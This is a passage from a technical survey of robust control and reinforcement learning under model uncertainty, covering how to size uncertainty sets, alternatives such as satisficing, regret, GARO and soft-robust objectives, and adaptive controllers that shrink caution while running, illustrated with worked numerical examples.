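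The radius that guarantees a coverage of 1 − α is the range of possible outcomes multiplied by the sum of two errors. The first is the error in the fitted curve, which shrinks as the calibration data grow. The second comes from representing the forecast by m random scenarios and equals √(log(4/α)/2m). For power cuts lasting up to 48 hours and a coverage of 90 per cent, 1,000 scenarios add 2.1 hours to the radius and 100,000 add 0.2 hours. Part of the caution therefore comes from limited computation, which is usually easier to fix than limited data.

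Zhou and colleagues compared their method, which corrects the forecast, with periodic refitting in four simulated problems. With enough data, refitting became competitive when the true distribution had only shifted, but the corrected forecasts gave lower regret when its spread or tails did not match the model. They also planned for power cuts in Indianapolis, using a forecast from 2014 to 2016 and making monthly decisions from 2017. The ordinary robust method became more and more conservative, while the methods with corrected forecasts had much lower regret for most of the period. One of these methods used no robustness at all, so much of the improvement may come from a better nominal model rather than a better uncertainty set. The theory covers a single numerical outcome and assumes independent calibration data, but monthly records from a changing power grid may not be independent.

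### When the controller changes the data

The conformal and decision-aware tests above involve separate decisions, such as dividing a budget or choosing a portfolio. In feedback control, each action affects the next state, so changing the radius can change the errors it has to cover.

Suppose a robot drives at 0.5 m/s during calibration, and 90 per cent of its position errors are below 2 cm. The designer adopts a margin of 2 cm, which is smaller than the old one and lets the robot drive at 1 m/s. If the errors are normally distributed and double when the speed doubles, only 59 per cent of them now fall within the margin. The ranking argument fails because the new errors come from a faster robot than the one calibrated. A second calibration at 1 m/s would give a margin of 4 cm, which might force the robot back to 0.5 m/s, where that margin is twice as large as necessary.

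Successive errors from one drive also resemble one another, so a thousand errors recorded in a minute carry much less information than a thousand from separate drives. Designers can treat each complete drive as one calibration case and use its largest error as the score. This makes exchangeability more believable, as long as the controller and the conditions stay the same. However, 90 per cent coverage takes at least 9 drives, and 99 per cent takes at least 99. To deal with the change in speed, designers can fix the new margin and controller before recording fresh drives with them. If the errors exceed the margin too often, they have to change the design and collect new data.

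## Can a designer avoid choosing a size?

Every data-driven way of setting a radius requires the designer to supply something, such as a coverage level, a prior or a set of test conditions. Some researchers have instead changed the objective so that the designer chooses an acceptable cost, a benchmark or a share of bad cases. These are often easier to choose than a distance between models, but most of them still fix a radius indirectly. The others require the designer to specify the largest possible error or a probability for each model.

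### An acceptable cost

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for settling on an option that is good enough. Long, Sim and Zhou (2023) apply the idea to model error in *Robust Satisficing*. The designer names a target cost τ and looks for the policy π with the smallest rate k that satisfies

J(π, M) ≤ τ + k × (distance from M₀ to M), for every model M.

Under the slope rule, the cost must meet the target τ if the nominal model is right, and may rise in proportion to the error if it is wrong. The best policy keeps this rise as slow as possible. Under a related range rule, the best policy keeps the cost at or below τ over the largest possible radius.

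The two rules can give very different controllers for the same target. Take the scalar system with equal cost weights and a nominal value of a = 1.05, and suppose the true value differs from it by at most 0.4. The target is 1.784, which is 5.4 per cent above the lowest possible nominal cost. The slope rule gives a gain of −0.840 and guarantees that the cost stays below 1.784 plus 2.33 times the error. This is the worst-case controller for a radius of 0.2, and its cost is 5.4 per cent above the minimum even when the nominal model is right. The range rule gives the worst-case controller for a radius of 0.056, which keeps the cost within 1.784 for errors up to that size. On the nominal model, its cost is only 0.4 per cent above the minimum.

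Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2025), in *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, tested both rules on problems where an algorithm learns an unknown reward function by trial. The designer sets a reward threshold. In each round the algorithm picks a setting, a disturbance shifts it, and the algorithm observes a noisy reward at the shifted point. For comparison, Saday et al. also ran StableOpt, which maximises the worst-case reward within an assumed radius, with radii that were too small, correct and too large. They scored each algorithm by its total shortfall below the threshold, averaged over 100 runs.

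| Test | StableOpt with a wrong radius | StableOpt with the right radius |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial function | Kept falling short; both satisficing rules did better | Not clearly better or worse than the range rule |
| Insulin doses for simulated patients | Both satisficing rules did better | Best of all the algorithms |
| Controller for a simulated pendulum | The range rule did better; the slope rule sometimes did | The range rule still did better |

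In the insulin test, the algorithm used a patient's estimate of the carbohydrates in a meal to choose a dose between 0 and 15 units. The estimate was typically off by about the amount of carbohydrate in two slices of bread. The strongest practical argument for satisficing is that a clinician can name a target for blood sugar more easily than a radius for errors in these estimates.

The score favours satisficing because reward above the threshold doesn't count. If the reward function were fully known, maximising StableOpt's objective with the right radius would also meet any threshold that some setting can meet at that radius. So the range rule's advantage on the pendulum must come from how the algorithms learn, or from disturbances milder than the worst case.

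The target also has to be attainable. When Saday and colleagues tripled the size of the disturbance on the artificial function, no setting could guarantee the threshold, and every algorithm kept falling short. The best performer was a compromise between the two rules, in which the permitted shortfall grows with the square of the disturbance. The paper's guarantee that the range algorithm's average shortfall shrinks to zero assumes that the disturbance never exceeds the radius at which the threshold is attainable, though the designer doesn't have to enter that radius.

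### A radius chosen indirectly

Both rules returned worst-case controllers in the scalar example, and this was not a coincidence. Kurtz and van Parys (2026) prove in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* that, under typical convexity conditions, the slope rule always has a solution that is also a worst-case design for some radius. The main conditions are that the cost is convex in the design and concave in the model, and that the sets of designs and models are convex and bounded.

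Under these conditions, a design's guaranteed cost rises more and more slowly as the radius grows, while the cost the slope rule allows rises in a straight line. The line touches the curve at one radius, and the chosen design has the lowest guaranteed cost of any design at that radius. In one of their examples, placing a delivery hub near its customers, a target 4 per cent above the nominal cost is equivalent to a Wasserstein radius of 0.1.

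The range rule gives a worst-case design even without convexity, as long as guaranteed costs rise continuously with the radius. If another design had a lower guaranteed cost at the largest radius found by the rule, it would also meet the target at a slightly larger radius, so the radius found would not be the largest.

When convexity fails, the slope rule can pick an option that is not the best worst-case choice at any radius. Kurtz and van Parys give an example with three options, whose guaranteed costs at radius r are 2r, 1 + r and 0.5 + 1.77r. A target of 0.5 rules out the second option, whose cost is 1 even with no error. The rule then picks the third option over the first because its cost rises more slowly with r. But at every radius, one of the two rejected options has a lower guaranteed cost. At a radius of 1, both have a guaranteed cost of 2, compared with 2.27 for the chosen option.

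The slope rule can also have no solution. In the scalar system, every fixed gain has an infinite cost once the error is large enough, so no finite rate k covers every possible value of a. The example above had a solution only because it limited the error to 0.4, which is itself a choice of size.

Setting a target can still be a better way to choose a radius. A manager who can't judge whether a radius of 0.2 is reasonable may know that a 5 per cent higher running cost is acceptable. But the target doesn't reflect how accurate the model is. With a target of 1.784, the slope rule returns the same controller whether the estimate of a came from ten measurements or ten thousand. If the estimate is almost exact, the extra 5.4 per cent is entirely over-conservatism.

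### Regret against a benchmark

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimising regret in 1951 as a less pessimistic alternative to Wald's worst-case rule. For an uncertainty set U(r), the designer chooses π to minimise

the maximum over M in U(r) of J(π, M) − J*(M),

where J*(M) is the oracle's cost on model M. A model that is expensive for everybody no longer dominates the design. Fujinami and colleagues used this objective for their robust controller, and in the scalar system with a radius of 0.4 it cuts the loss on the nominal model to 2.6 per cent. In return, if a is 1.45, the cost is 16 per cent above the best possible for that value, which the worst-case controller achieves. The designer still has to choose the radius.

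Regret-optimal control measures a controller against one that knows every future disturbance in advance, which is a more demanding benchmark than the oracle. Suppose that, for one sequence of disturbances, the benchmark's cost is 100 and the real controller's is 105. For another sequence, the costs are 10 and 40. Minimising the worst-case cost concentrates on the first sequence, where the cost can fall by at most 5, while minimising regret concentrates on the second, where the controller's cost is 30 above the benchmark's.

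The basic form limits only the total size of the disturbances, and this limit does not affect the design. With linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, doubling every disturbance multiplies the regret of every linear controller by four, so the best controller stays the same. The same argument applies to worst-case cost, so a designer does not need regret to avoid choosing the total size. The set of allowed disturbances still contains every pattern of a given total size, including patterns that never occur in practice.

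Al Taha and Bitar (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets*, treat the disturbances as random and minimise the highest expected regret over an ambiguity set of distributions. When the mean is known to be zero, this set contains every distribution whose covariance lies within r of an estimate Σ̂. In one version, where distance is the largest error in the variance in any direction, the worst-case covariance is always Σ̂ + rI, where I is the identity matrix. This adds r to the variance of every disturbance. As r grows, the correlations estimated from the data matter less, and the design approaches the classical linear quadratic controller, which treats the disturbances as uncorrelated and equally large.

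They simulated a system with a position and a velocity over ten steps. Each set of disturbances had 22 numbers, and they designed each controller from only 23 recorded sets, although the covariance has 253 separate entries. They varied the radius r from 0.0001 to 10,000 and repeated the experiment 200 times. When the disturbances were uncorrelated over time, all the robust controllers improved on the nominal one as the radius first increased. At larger radii several got worse, and the controller that minimised worst-case cost over a Wasserstein set ended up worse than the nominal one.

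The regret controller based on the largest variance error did best, and at its best radius it matched a controller designed with the true covariance. A very large radius did not hurt this controller because the true disturbances in the test were uncorrelated and equally large, as the design assumes in the limit of a large radius. It would hurt if the disturbances were strongly correlated.

Al Taha and Bitar then varied the correlation between successive disturbances and used the best radius for each robust method at each correlation. The worst-case-cost controller had the lowest cost in a narrow band of high correlations, where costs were highest. Outside that band, the regret controllers did substantially better. Al Taha and Bitar needed the true distribution to find the best radius, so the comparison leaves out the difficulty of choosing a radius without it. They suggest using cross-validation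 to choose one.

Some of the improvement may come from the shape of the set rather than from minimising regret. For the set based on the largest variance error, the worst covariance is Σ̂ + rI whichever controller the designer picks. The cost of the benchmark with perfect foresight also doesn't depend on the controller, so minimising the worst expected cost over this set gives the same controller as minimising the worst expected regret. A fairer test of minimising regret compares the two controllers that use the same Wasserstein set.

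### When regret gives less protection than no robustness

A design that minimises regret can perform worse than the nominal design both on the nominal model and in the worst case. Suppose a delivery robot can take route A or route B, and route B passes a gate that is usually locked.

| | Normal day | Heavy traffic | Gate open | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 min | 20 min | 10 min | 8 min |
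| Route B | 11 min | 21 min | 2 min | 1 min |

The nominal design and the worst-case design both choose route A. The minimum-regret design chooses route B, because taking route A would waste 8 minutes if the gate were open. The robot then arrives a minute later than it would on route A, both on normal days and in heavy traffic.

Kurtz and van Parys make this objection with the delivery hub, whose cost is the average squared distance to the customers. The hub's regret is its squared distance from the customers' true average location. If customers can be anywhere, the possible average locations form a ball around the nominal one, so minimising regret puts the hub at the centre of that ball, the nominal location, whatever the radius. In a second version, where customers live in a limited area, the regret-minimising hub had a higher guaranteed cost than the nominal hub at every radius.

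These examples show that the problem can occur, but not that it is common. In the scalar system, the regret controller is much more protective than the nominal one, with a cost of 2.91 at a = 1.45 against the nominal controller's 3.82. Designers can check for the problem by calculating the guaranteed cost of both designs. A regret design that is worse on that measure and on the nominal model is worth using only if the favourable cases are likely enough.

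### Competing with every radius at once

Kurtz and van Parys propose a different benchmark. For a design x and a radius r, they define the adversarial regret A(x, r) as the guaranteed cost of x at r minus the lowest guaranteed cost any design can achieve at r. Both terms are worst-case costs, so an open gate no longer affects the choice. Route A has an adversarial regret of zero whether the set contains only the normal day or all three cases.

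Their method, globalized adversarial regret optimization (GARO), finds the design with the smallest α for which

A(x, r) ≤ α × φ(r), for every radius r up to a chosen maximum.

The designer chooses the function φ. If φ(r) is 1, the design's guaranteed cost is at most α above the lowest possible at every radius r. If φ(r) is the lowest possible guaranteed cost at radius r, α limits the excess as a percentage of that cost. In the scalar system with radii up to 0.4, the percentage version gives a gain of −0.860, and its guaranteed cost is within 6.6 per cent of the lowest possible at every radius in that range.

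An ordinary worst-case design has a guarantee only up to the radius it was designed for, whereas GARO's guarantee covers the whole range. Kurtz and van Parys point out that this suits safety rules that require engineers to report risks at several probability levels. But α may be large, in which case no single design performs well at every radius and the designer has to decide which radii matter most.

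The maximum radius still affects the result. If the largest error in the scalar system is 0.6 instead of 0.4, the gain changes from −0.860 to −0.950 and the loss on the nominal model doubles to about 13.5 per cent. The worst-case controller loses 24 per cent at that radius, so GARO reduces the penalty for setting the maximum too high but doesn't remove it.

In some problems, GARO reduces to balancing nominal against worst-case performance, as Xu and Mannor's older method does with a weighted sum. This happens when every design's guaranteed cost rises linearly with the radius and φ is linear or flattens out as r grows, because then only a radius of zero and the maximum radius matter. GARO sets the balance by equalising two losses, while Xu and Mannor leave it to the decision maker.

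Kurtz and van Parys tested the method on a purchasing problem in which the buyer has to meet a total requirement by choosing from 50 items with uncertain prices. They used 4,000 sets of prices for each design and another 1,000 to test it, and repeated this for 25 combinations of problem and data. They measured each worst-case design's radius as a share of the radius that contained 99 per cent of the training data, using squared distances. When prices were normally distributed, good compromises between the average and the worst test cost required a share of 0.12 or less. Above about 0.17, both costs rose.

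The sets that performed well contained none of the 4,000 training points. Kurtz and van Parys conclude that the guarantees of such sets are practically useless, because they apply only to prices inside the set. This can happen because nearly all points in 50 dimensions lie far from the centre. For normally distributed prices, the squared distance of a typical point is about 50, and 99 per cent of points are within about 76. A share of 0.12 gives a limit of about 9, and a random point has a less than one in a billion chance of falling within it.

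This empty set still provides considerable protection. The buyer's total cost is a weighted sum of the prices, and its worst case over the set is the expected cost plus √9, or 3, standard deviations. A normally distributed cost exceeds this level only about once in 750 purchases. The Bayesian sets of Russel and Petrik rely on the same effect. The buyer has to justify the three-standard-deviation limit by the distribution of the total cost, though, not by the coverage of the set.

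On the same data, GARO gave a better compromise between average and worst cost than the other methods for most choices of φ, and its guarantees were tighter over nearly all the test data. Satisficing did nearly as well but was sensitive to the choice of target. Minimising regret returned the nominal design at small radii and performed very badly at larger ones. However, Kurtz and van Parys could compute only an approximate version of it.

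The results were more mixed for prices with rare, extreme values. The versions of GARO that allowed more regret at large radii had some of the lowest average costs, but their worst costs were higher than those of most other methods. The version with a constant φ had nearly the lowest worst cost. A designer therefore still has to balance average and worst-case performance, but does so by choosing φ instead of a radius. GARO took about six seconds to run on the normally distributed data, while the other methods took about one second or less. The tests covered single decisions with uncertain costs, not feedback control, where each decision affects the next.

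### Averages and bad cases

Soft-robust methods replace the adversary with a probability for each model and minimise the average cost. In *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (2018), Derman, Mankowitz and colleagues developed a learning algorithm for this objective and proved that it converges. They report that its policies remained robust to model error in simulated tasks without the excessive caution of worst-case policies.

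The result depends on whether the designer averages over single steps or whole runs. Suppose a machine has either no chance of breaking or a 20 per cent chance at every step, and the designer considers both equally likely. Averaging at each step gives a breakdown probability of 10 per cent, so the machine has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten steps. But if the same model applies throughout, the chance is the average of 100 and 11 per cent, or about 55 per cent. The soft-robust version of Mankowitz and colleagues averages the next state's value at every step. This is equivalent to planning for a single model with the average transition probabilities, which is certainty equivalence with a different nominal model.

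A policy that does well on average can also do very badly on a few unlikely models. One remedy is to average only over the worst fraction q of the models. If q is 1, this is the ordinary average, and as q approaches 0 it becomes the worst case. Percentile objectives instead minimise the cost that the policy stays within for, say, 90 per cent of the models, regardless of how high the cost is for the other 10 per cent. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, found that some forms of this percentile problem are easy to solve and others are intractable.

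The table uses the scalar system to show how cautious each objective is. It assumes that a lies between 0.65 and 1.45 and, where an objective needs probabilities, that every value is equally likely. Losses are relative to the best controller for the true value of a.

| Objective to minimise | Gain | Loss if a = 1.05 | Loss if a = 1.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal cost | −0.66 | 0 | 53% |
| Average cost | −0.76 | 1.6% | 21% |
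| Largest regret | −0.78 | 2.6% | 16% |
| Slope rule with a target of 1.784 | −0.84 | 5.4% | 8.5% |
| GARO, percentage version | −0.86 | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Average over the worst fifth | −0.96 | 14% | 1% |
| Worst cost | −1.04 | 22% | 0 |

A designer could obtain every controller in this table from the worst-case rule by picking some radius between 0 and 0.4, because the controller has only one gain to adjust. When the designer has more decisions to make, the objectives can lead to designs that the worst-case rule would not produce at any radius. In the hub example, GARO gave a location that the worst-case rule did not give at any radius.

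Averages and percentiles depend on the probabilities that the designer gives to the models, and these may be wrong too. The designer can guard against this by placing the uncertainty set around the prior instead of around the model:

choose π to minimise the maximum, over priors ν close to ν₀, of the average of J(π, M) with M drawn from ν.

Statisticians call this rule Γ-minimax and have long used it. Suppose a is either 1.05 or 1.45, and the designer's prior gives 1.45 a probability of 10 per cent, a figure that could be wrong by 10 percentage points. The worst prior then gives 1.45 a probability of 20 per cent, and the controller for a radius of 0.2 has the lowest average cost, as in the earlier table of test runs. A designer who trusted the prior completely would choose a radius of 0.1, and one who guarded against an adversary able to pick a = 1.45 would choose 0.4.

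An adversary who chooses a prior can do less damage than one who chooses transitions, because the harm does not build up from step to step. In this example, the adversary can make 1.45 more likely but never certain. The designer still has to choose another radius, for how far the prior might be wrong. If every prior in the set excludes the true model, none of them protects against it.

### Choosing between equally safe policies

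A designer can remove some caution without changing the uncertainty set or weakening the guarantee. Suppose action A earns 5 under every model, while action B earns 5 under the worst model and 9 under the nominal one. Both guarantee 5, so the worst-case rule ranks them equally, and an algorithm may return A simply because it is listed first. Choosing B keeps the same guarantee and earns 4 more if the nominal model is right.

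*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) turns this into a general criterion. Among the policies with the highest guaranteed return, the designer chooses one that no other policy improves on when the adversary is not fully hostile. The paper proves that such policies always exist and gives an algorithm for finding them that takes only slightly longer than ordinary robust value iteration.

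If the adversary may choose separately for each state and action, a designer can apply a simple version in two passes. The first pass runs robust value iteration and keeps only the actions with the highest robust value in each state. Any policy built from these actions has the same guaranteed return. The second pass finds the best of these policies under the nominal model.

Ties are most common when the uncertainty set is very large. In Grand-Clément's example, where every policy has a guaranteed value of 0, the second pass picks the action that is more likely to succeed under the nominal model.

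The criterion does not help when the guarantees differ even slightly. If action B earned 4.99 in the worst case, the designer would have to choose action A, even though B earns 9 under the nominal model. A designer could accept actions within a small tolerance of the best, but the losses add up over time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 in every state can lower the guaranteed return by as much as 1.

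## Can caution be reduced while the system is running?

A designer can start with a large uncertainty set and use an adaptive controller to shrink it while the system is running. Each new observation may be inconsistent with some of the models in the set. The controller discards those models and redesigns its policy for the rest.

### Discarding models that the data contradict

An example is the scalar system x' = a·x + u + w, with equal cost weights and a disturbance w that never exceeds 0.1 in magnitude. The true value of a is 1.05, but the designer knows only that it lies between 0.65 and 1.45. As in the earlier calculations, the worst-case controller for this range has a cost 22 per cent higher than the oracle's.

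After one transition, x, u and x' are known, but w is not. Since a = (x' − u − w)/x, the possible values of a form an interval of width 0.2/|x|. A transition from x = 1 confines a to an interval of width 0.2. If the disturbance was zero, this interval runs from 0.95 to 1.15, and the loss for the redesigned controller is 1.3 per cent. Other disturbances put the top of the interval between 1.05 and 1.25, for a loss of at most 5.4 per cent. A transition from x = 0.1 gives an interval of width 2. With no disturbance, this runs from 0.05 to 2.05, which rules out nothing in the original range.

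The true value always stays in the set if it was there at the start and no disturbance exceeds its bound. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (2026) proves this for controllers that measure only some outputs of the system. Both conditions matter. If a disturbance of 0.2, which exceeds the bound, occurred at x = 1, the new interval would run from 1.15 to 1.35, and the controller would discard the true value.

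*Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) builds each new set of possible models from a statistical error bound and keeps only the part that overlaps with the previous set. The set therefore never grows, and it contains the true system with high probability throughout. A plan that is safe for every model in a set is also safe for every model in any subset, so an update cannot leave the predictive controller without a plan. The method uses the set only to enforce the safety limits, and plans for performance with a single best estimate. *Adaptive Tube MPC* (2026) also keeps a single estimate alongside the set, and moves the estimate back inside whenever an update would take it out.

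### When caution prevents learning

A controller learns most when the state is far from zero, but it is designed to keep the state near zero. The worst-case controller above cancels almost all of each disturbance in one step, so the state rarely goes beyond 0.1. Every interval it observes is then at least about 2 wide.

A wide interval can still be useful if one end is close to the true value, which happens when the disturbance is near its bound. If the disturbances are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, it takes about 40 steps on average to bring the top of the set within 0.1 of the true value, so caution falls quickly without any special effort.

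But suppose the designer assumed disturbances of up to 0.1 to be safe, and the real ones never exceed 0.05. The state then stays within about 0.05 of zero, and every interval extends at least 0.98 on both sides of the true value of a. The original range extends only 0.4 on each side, so the controller never discards any models, and the 22 per cent loss is permanent. A generous disturbance bound therefore adds its own safety margin and also stops the controller from learning about a.

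The nominal controller would learn nothing here either, because it keeps the state small too. The two controllers differ more when the cost function weights the input 1,000 times as heavily as the state. A controller designed for a radius of 0.1 then typically keeps the state about half as far from zero as the nominal controller does, so its observations are about half as informative.

A controller can also push the system deliberately to learn more. In the example with small disturbances, pushing the state to 0.5 narrows the interval to 0.4 and typically lowers the loss from 22 to about 5 per cent. If the disturbances are spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, the new controller takes about 3,200 steps to make up for the push. Pushing the state to 1 lowers the loss to about 1 per cent, but takes about 10,000 steps to make up for, so an experiment may not be worthwhile for a short task.

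*Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (Daniels, Teutsch and colleagues, 2025) builds such experiments into a predictive controller. It adds a penalty that grows with the predicted volume of the uncertainty set, so the controller tends to choose inputs that will shrink the set. Calculating the exact volume would be too slow, so the penalty uses the volume of an ellipsoid drawn around the set. The controller still enforces the safety limits for every model in the set, and it returns to its normal objective as its estimates improve. In simulation, it identified faults faster than both a passive method and an adaptive method that only required the inputs to vary enough.

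### Exploration in reinforcement learning

A robust policy in a Markov decision process can have the same problem, because it avoids actions that might be harmful and so never finds out whether they are. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Derman, Mann and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with a posterior, a probability distribution over transition probabilities that the agent updates after each episode. The uncertainty set is a region around the posterior average. The agent calculates the robust value of each action and adds a random bonus, which tends to be larger for actions it has rarely tried.

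The update moves the centre of the uncertainty set but leaves its radius fixed, because recalculating the radius would be too hard. In the neural-network version, DQN-URBE, the centre is fixed too, and only the exploration bonus changes with experience. The DQN-URBE experiments therefore test exploration more than the effect of a shrinking set.

One of these experiments uses cart-pole, a simulated task in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole. The nominal pole length was 0.75, and the uncertainty set contained 15 lengths drawn at random around it. An ordinary robust agent coped with other lengths but did poorly at the nominal one. DQN-URBE did best both at the nominal length and with longer poles, and it visited a much wider range of states. After both agents had finished learning, Derman and colleagues changed the length to 1.25. DQN-URBE had learned more slowly at first, but it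 recovered much faster, and the robust agent never returned to its best reward.

Both agents tried to learn robust values for a fixed uncertainty set, so a smaller set cannot explain the difference. The robust agent probably explored too little to find a good robust policy. An engineer who sees a robust policy perform badly on the nominal model could therefore try more exploration before reducing the set's radius.

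In another of their tests, the set itself was clearly too wide. A simulated rover crosses a grid and may fail whenever it moves towards the goal. The nominal probability of failure was 0.5 per cent per move, but the set contained 15 probabilities drawn from between 0 and 100 per cent. The robust agent never reached the goal, even under the nominal model, while DQN-URBE usually did.

In *Targeted Uncertainty Reduction in Robust MDPs*, Gadot, Wang and colleagues (2023) choose where to collect data by calculating how the robust return changes with the radius. Take the simple case where only the rewards are uncertain and the adversary may lower each one separately. For a fixed policy, each state's uncertain reward then lowers the guaranteed return by its radius times the discounted number of visits to that state. Suppose the policy makes 80 discounted visits to state A and 20 to state B, and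 the radius is 1/√n after n measurements. If A has 100 measurements and B has 4, one more measurement raises the guaranteed return by 0.04 at A and by 1.06 at B. By this rule, a state that the policy never visits is not worth measuring, however uncertain its reward is.

Following only the rate of change can also hide a good option. Suppose a familiar action guarantees a reward of 5, while an unfamiliar one has a nominal reward of 10 and a radius of 6, so it guarantees only 4. Reducing the radius to 5.9 doesn't change the robust return, because the policy still picks the familiar action. Reducing it to 2 would raise the return from 5 to 8. A designer who looked only at the rate of change would never test the unfamiliar action, so designers should also estimate the effect of larger reductions. Gadot and colleagues illustrated their sampling algorithm in one small environment, so its value in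 larger problems is uncertain.

Learning is simpler when the designer has a short list of possible models. A hospital planning breast cancer screening, for example, may have one model from its own records, another from a national institute and a third from an international review. In *Online MDP with Prototypes Information*, Sun, Qi and Shen (2025) start with such a list, remove each model that the data contradict, and plan for the worst of the rest. They prove that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero if the true model is on the list and if models that are similar in one state are also similar in related states.

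Eliminating candidate models can be slow because the test must rarely reject the true one. With eight stages, four possible next states, 5,000 episodes and a 5 per cent chance of error, the rule cannot remove any model until one action has about 59 observations. Removing a model whose probabilities differ from the observed ones by 0.5 in total takes about 940 observations. In simulations on a small grid, the robust method did best in the early episodes, when data were scarce. The list of candidates became less useful as it grew longer, and with 10 randomly generated candidates, a standard learning algorithm that ignored the list did slightly better after about 2,000 episodes.

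### Policies that take the uncertainty as an input

Retraining a neural-network policy after every observation would take too long on a robot. In *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) instead train one policy for many uncertainty sets and give it the centre and width of the current set as inputs. When the set shrinks, the policy can become less cautious without retraining.

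Their method, SIRSA, combines this policy with system identification, which estimates the system's parameters from its recent behaviour. Several neural networks each predict the parameters, and the average and spread of their predictions become the centre and width of the new set. The policy maximises its average return over the worst part of that set.

One simulated task shows why a robot may need both adaptation and caution. A robot arm has to insert a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box fits only small pegs, while the farther one fits every size. The arm can work out how strongly its motors respond after a few movements, but it can't tell the peg's size before trying to insert it. It should therefore adapt to its motors but stay cautious about the peg's size by choosing the farther box.

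Xie and colleagues tested each method on 20 new uncertainty sets per task, with 50 simulated systems drawn from each set. The table shows results for the peg task and for a running robot called Half-cheetah, averaged over 10 training runs. "Worst" is the lowest return among the 50 systems.

| Method | Peg, worst | Peg, average | Running, worst | Running, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust to the full range | 43.2 | 75.1 | 2,272 | 2,717 |
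| Robust to the set it is given | 70.6 | 96.9 | 3,806 | 4,477 |
| System identification, average objective | 73.7 | 101.3 | 3,774 | 4,393 |
| SIRSA | 83.4 | 109.5 | 4,146 | 4,872 |
| Given the true parameters | 78.2 | 122.0 | 4,246 | 4,851 |

In the peg task, giving the policy the smaller set produced most of the improvement over the policy for the full range. Updating that set during the task added a smaller improvement. However, part of the benefit may come from easier training. When the researchers gave every method the full range on the running task, the second policy in the table still scored 3,360, against 1,516 for the first. Both policies had the same information, so the difference must come from how they were trained. On a simulated four-legged robot, all the methods performed about equally well.

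The initial set may also exclude the true parameters. When it did, SIRSA's performance declined more slowly than that of the robust policies that could not update their sets. SIRSA's estimates can move outside the original set, unlike those of a controller that only discards models. This flexibility means losing the guarantee. SIRSA's networks may all make the same mistake, which would produce a small set that excludes the true parameters.

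*PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) uses recent history to estimate hidden parameters such as mass and friction, and gives the estimates to both the policy and the learned model the policy trains on. Across five simulated tasks, its average return was 41 per cent higher than that of DreamerV2, the algorithm it extends, but the improvement varied greatly. Estimating a parameter helps most when the right action depends strongly on it. On a task that requires sorting heavy objects to the left and light ones to the right, a policy that cannot tell them apart has no good compromise, and the return rose from 168 to 555. On a walking task with variable friction, it rose only from 716 to 766. On a throwing task, a standard algorithm without any estimates did better than both PrivilegedDreamer and DreamerV2.

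PrivilegedDreamer produces a single estimate for each parameter rather than a set of possible values. If the estimate is wrong, the policy has no separate measure of uncertainty that could make it more cautious. Both methods also require a simulator that provides the true parameters during training.

### Cancelling the error instead of learning it

Some adaptive controllers compare the nominal model's predicted motion with the actual motion, treat the difference as an unknown force, and apply an input to cancel that force. They do this without building a list of possible models. In L1 adaptive control, a filter removes the rapid part of this correction. A faster filter cancels more of the error but passes on more noise and leaves less tolerance for delays, so the designer still has to choose how aggressive the controller is.

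Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan (2025), in *L1-DRAC*, extend this method to systems with random disturbances. Their controller needs no ambiguity set in advance and no samples from the true distribution. Instead, they assume that:

- the nominal system is stable when it has no random noise;
- the designer knows how the inputs act on the system;
- the unknown parts of the dynamics, including the noise, may grow with the state, but not too quickly.

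The unknown parts can otherwise have almost any form, so the designer doesn't have to express them as errors in mass or friction.

The controller guarantees that the true distribution of the state stays within a calculated Wasserstein distance of the nominal one at every moment. A planner can compute a path for the nominal system and keep this distance from obstacles. The ambiguity set follows from the design, so the designer doesn't choose its size directly. But calculating the distance before the system runs requires numerical limits on the unknown parts, and the designer has to judge how large those limits should be. If they are too loose, the planner will keep too far from obstacles, and the distance will not shrink even if the system turns out to behave like the nominal model.

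Earlier versions of L1 adaptive control have flown on a small-scale NASA transport aircraft, a Learjet and several drones, so the basic method works on hardware, but those flights did not test the new guarantee about distributions. The results of Derman, Xie, Byrd, Daniels and their colleagues all come from simulation, so they can't show how much a real machine gains when its controller becomes less cautious.

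### When the environment changes

A set narrowed using data from calm conditions may exclude later conditions. Suppose the scalar controller has narrowed its range for a to between 0.95 and 1.15, and then a jumps to 1.45. The controller designed for the smaller set still stabilises the system, but its cost is 23 per cent above the best possible. The original worst-case controller would have achieved the best possible cost.

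The controller may not detect the change. If the disturbances are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, a transition contradicts every model in the set after roughly ten steps. If they never exceed 0.05, a contradiction almost never occurs, and the controller keeps the wrong set indefinitely. A more dangerous change is easier to detect. If *a* jumps to 1.8, the system becomes unstable, and a contradiction is certain once the state passes about 0.31. Whether that is soon enough depends on how close the system is to its limits.

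Daniels and colleagues declare a fault when the set becomes empty or no longer contains the nominal model. If the set is empty, they return to the original set and start learning again. This has little downside while nothing changes, but the system has no guarantee between a change and its detection. A disturbance larger than the assumed bound can also cause a false alarm and erase everything the controller has learned.

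The controller can also forget old data, either by using only the most recent observations or by widening the set slightly at every step. If the parameter a can drift by up to 0.001 per step, an interval from 100 steps ago needs an extra 0.1 on each side. Even when the system isn't changing, forgetting prevents the set from becoming smaller than recent data allow. After a long calm period, the recent data contain little information, so the set grows and the controller becomes cautious again.

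A designer can also stop the uncertainty set from shrinking below a minimum radius. In the scalar example, a minimum of 0.1 around a correct estimate worsens performance by only 1.3 per cent. This protects against small changes immediately, without needing to detect them, but gives no guarantee against larger ones.

| Reply | What the designer chooses | Cost while nothing changes | Weakness after a change |
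|---|---|---|---|
| Change detection | The evidence needed for an alarm | Occasional false alarms | No guarantee until the alarm |
| Forgetting | A window length or drift rate | A set that never becomes very small | Slow response to sudden jumps |
| Minimum radius | The smallest allowed set | A small, permanent loss | No guarantee beyond the minimum |

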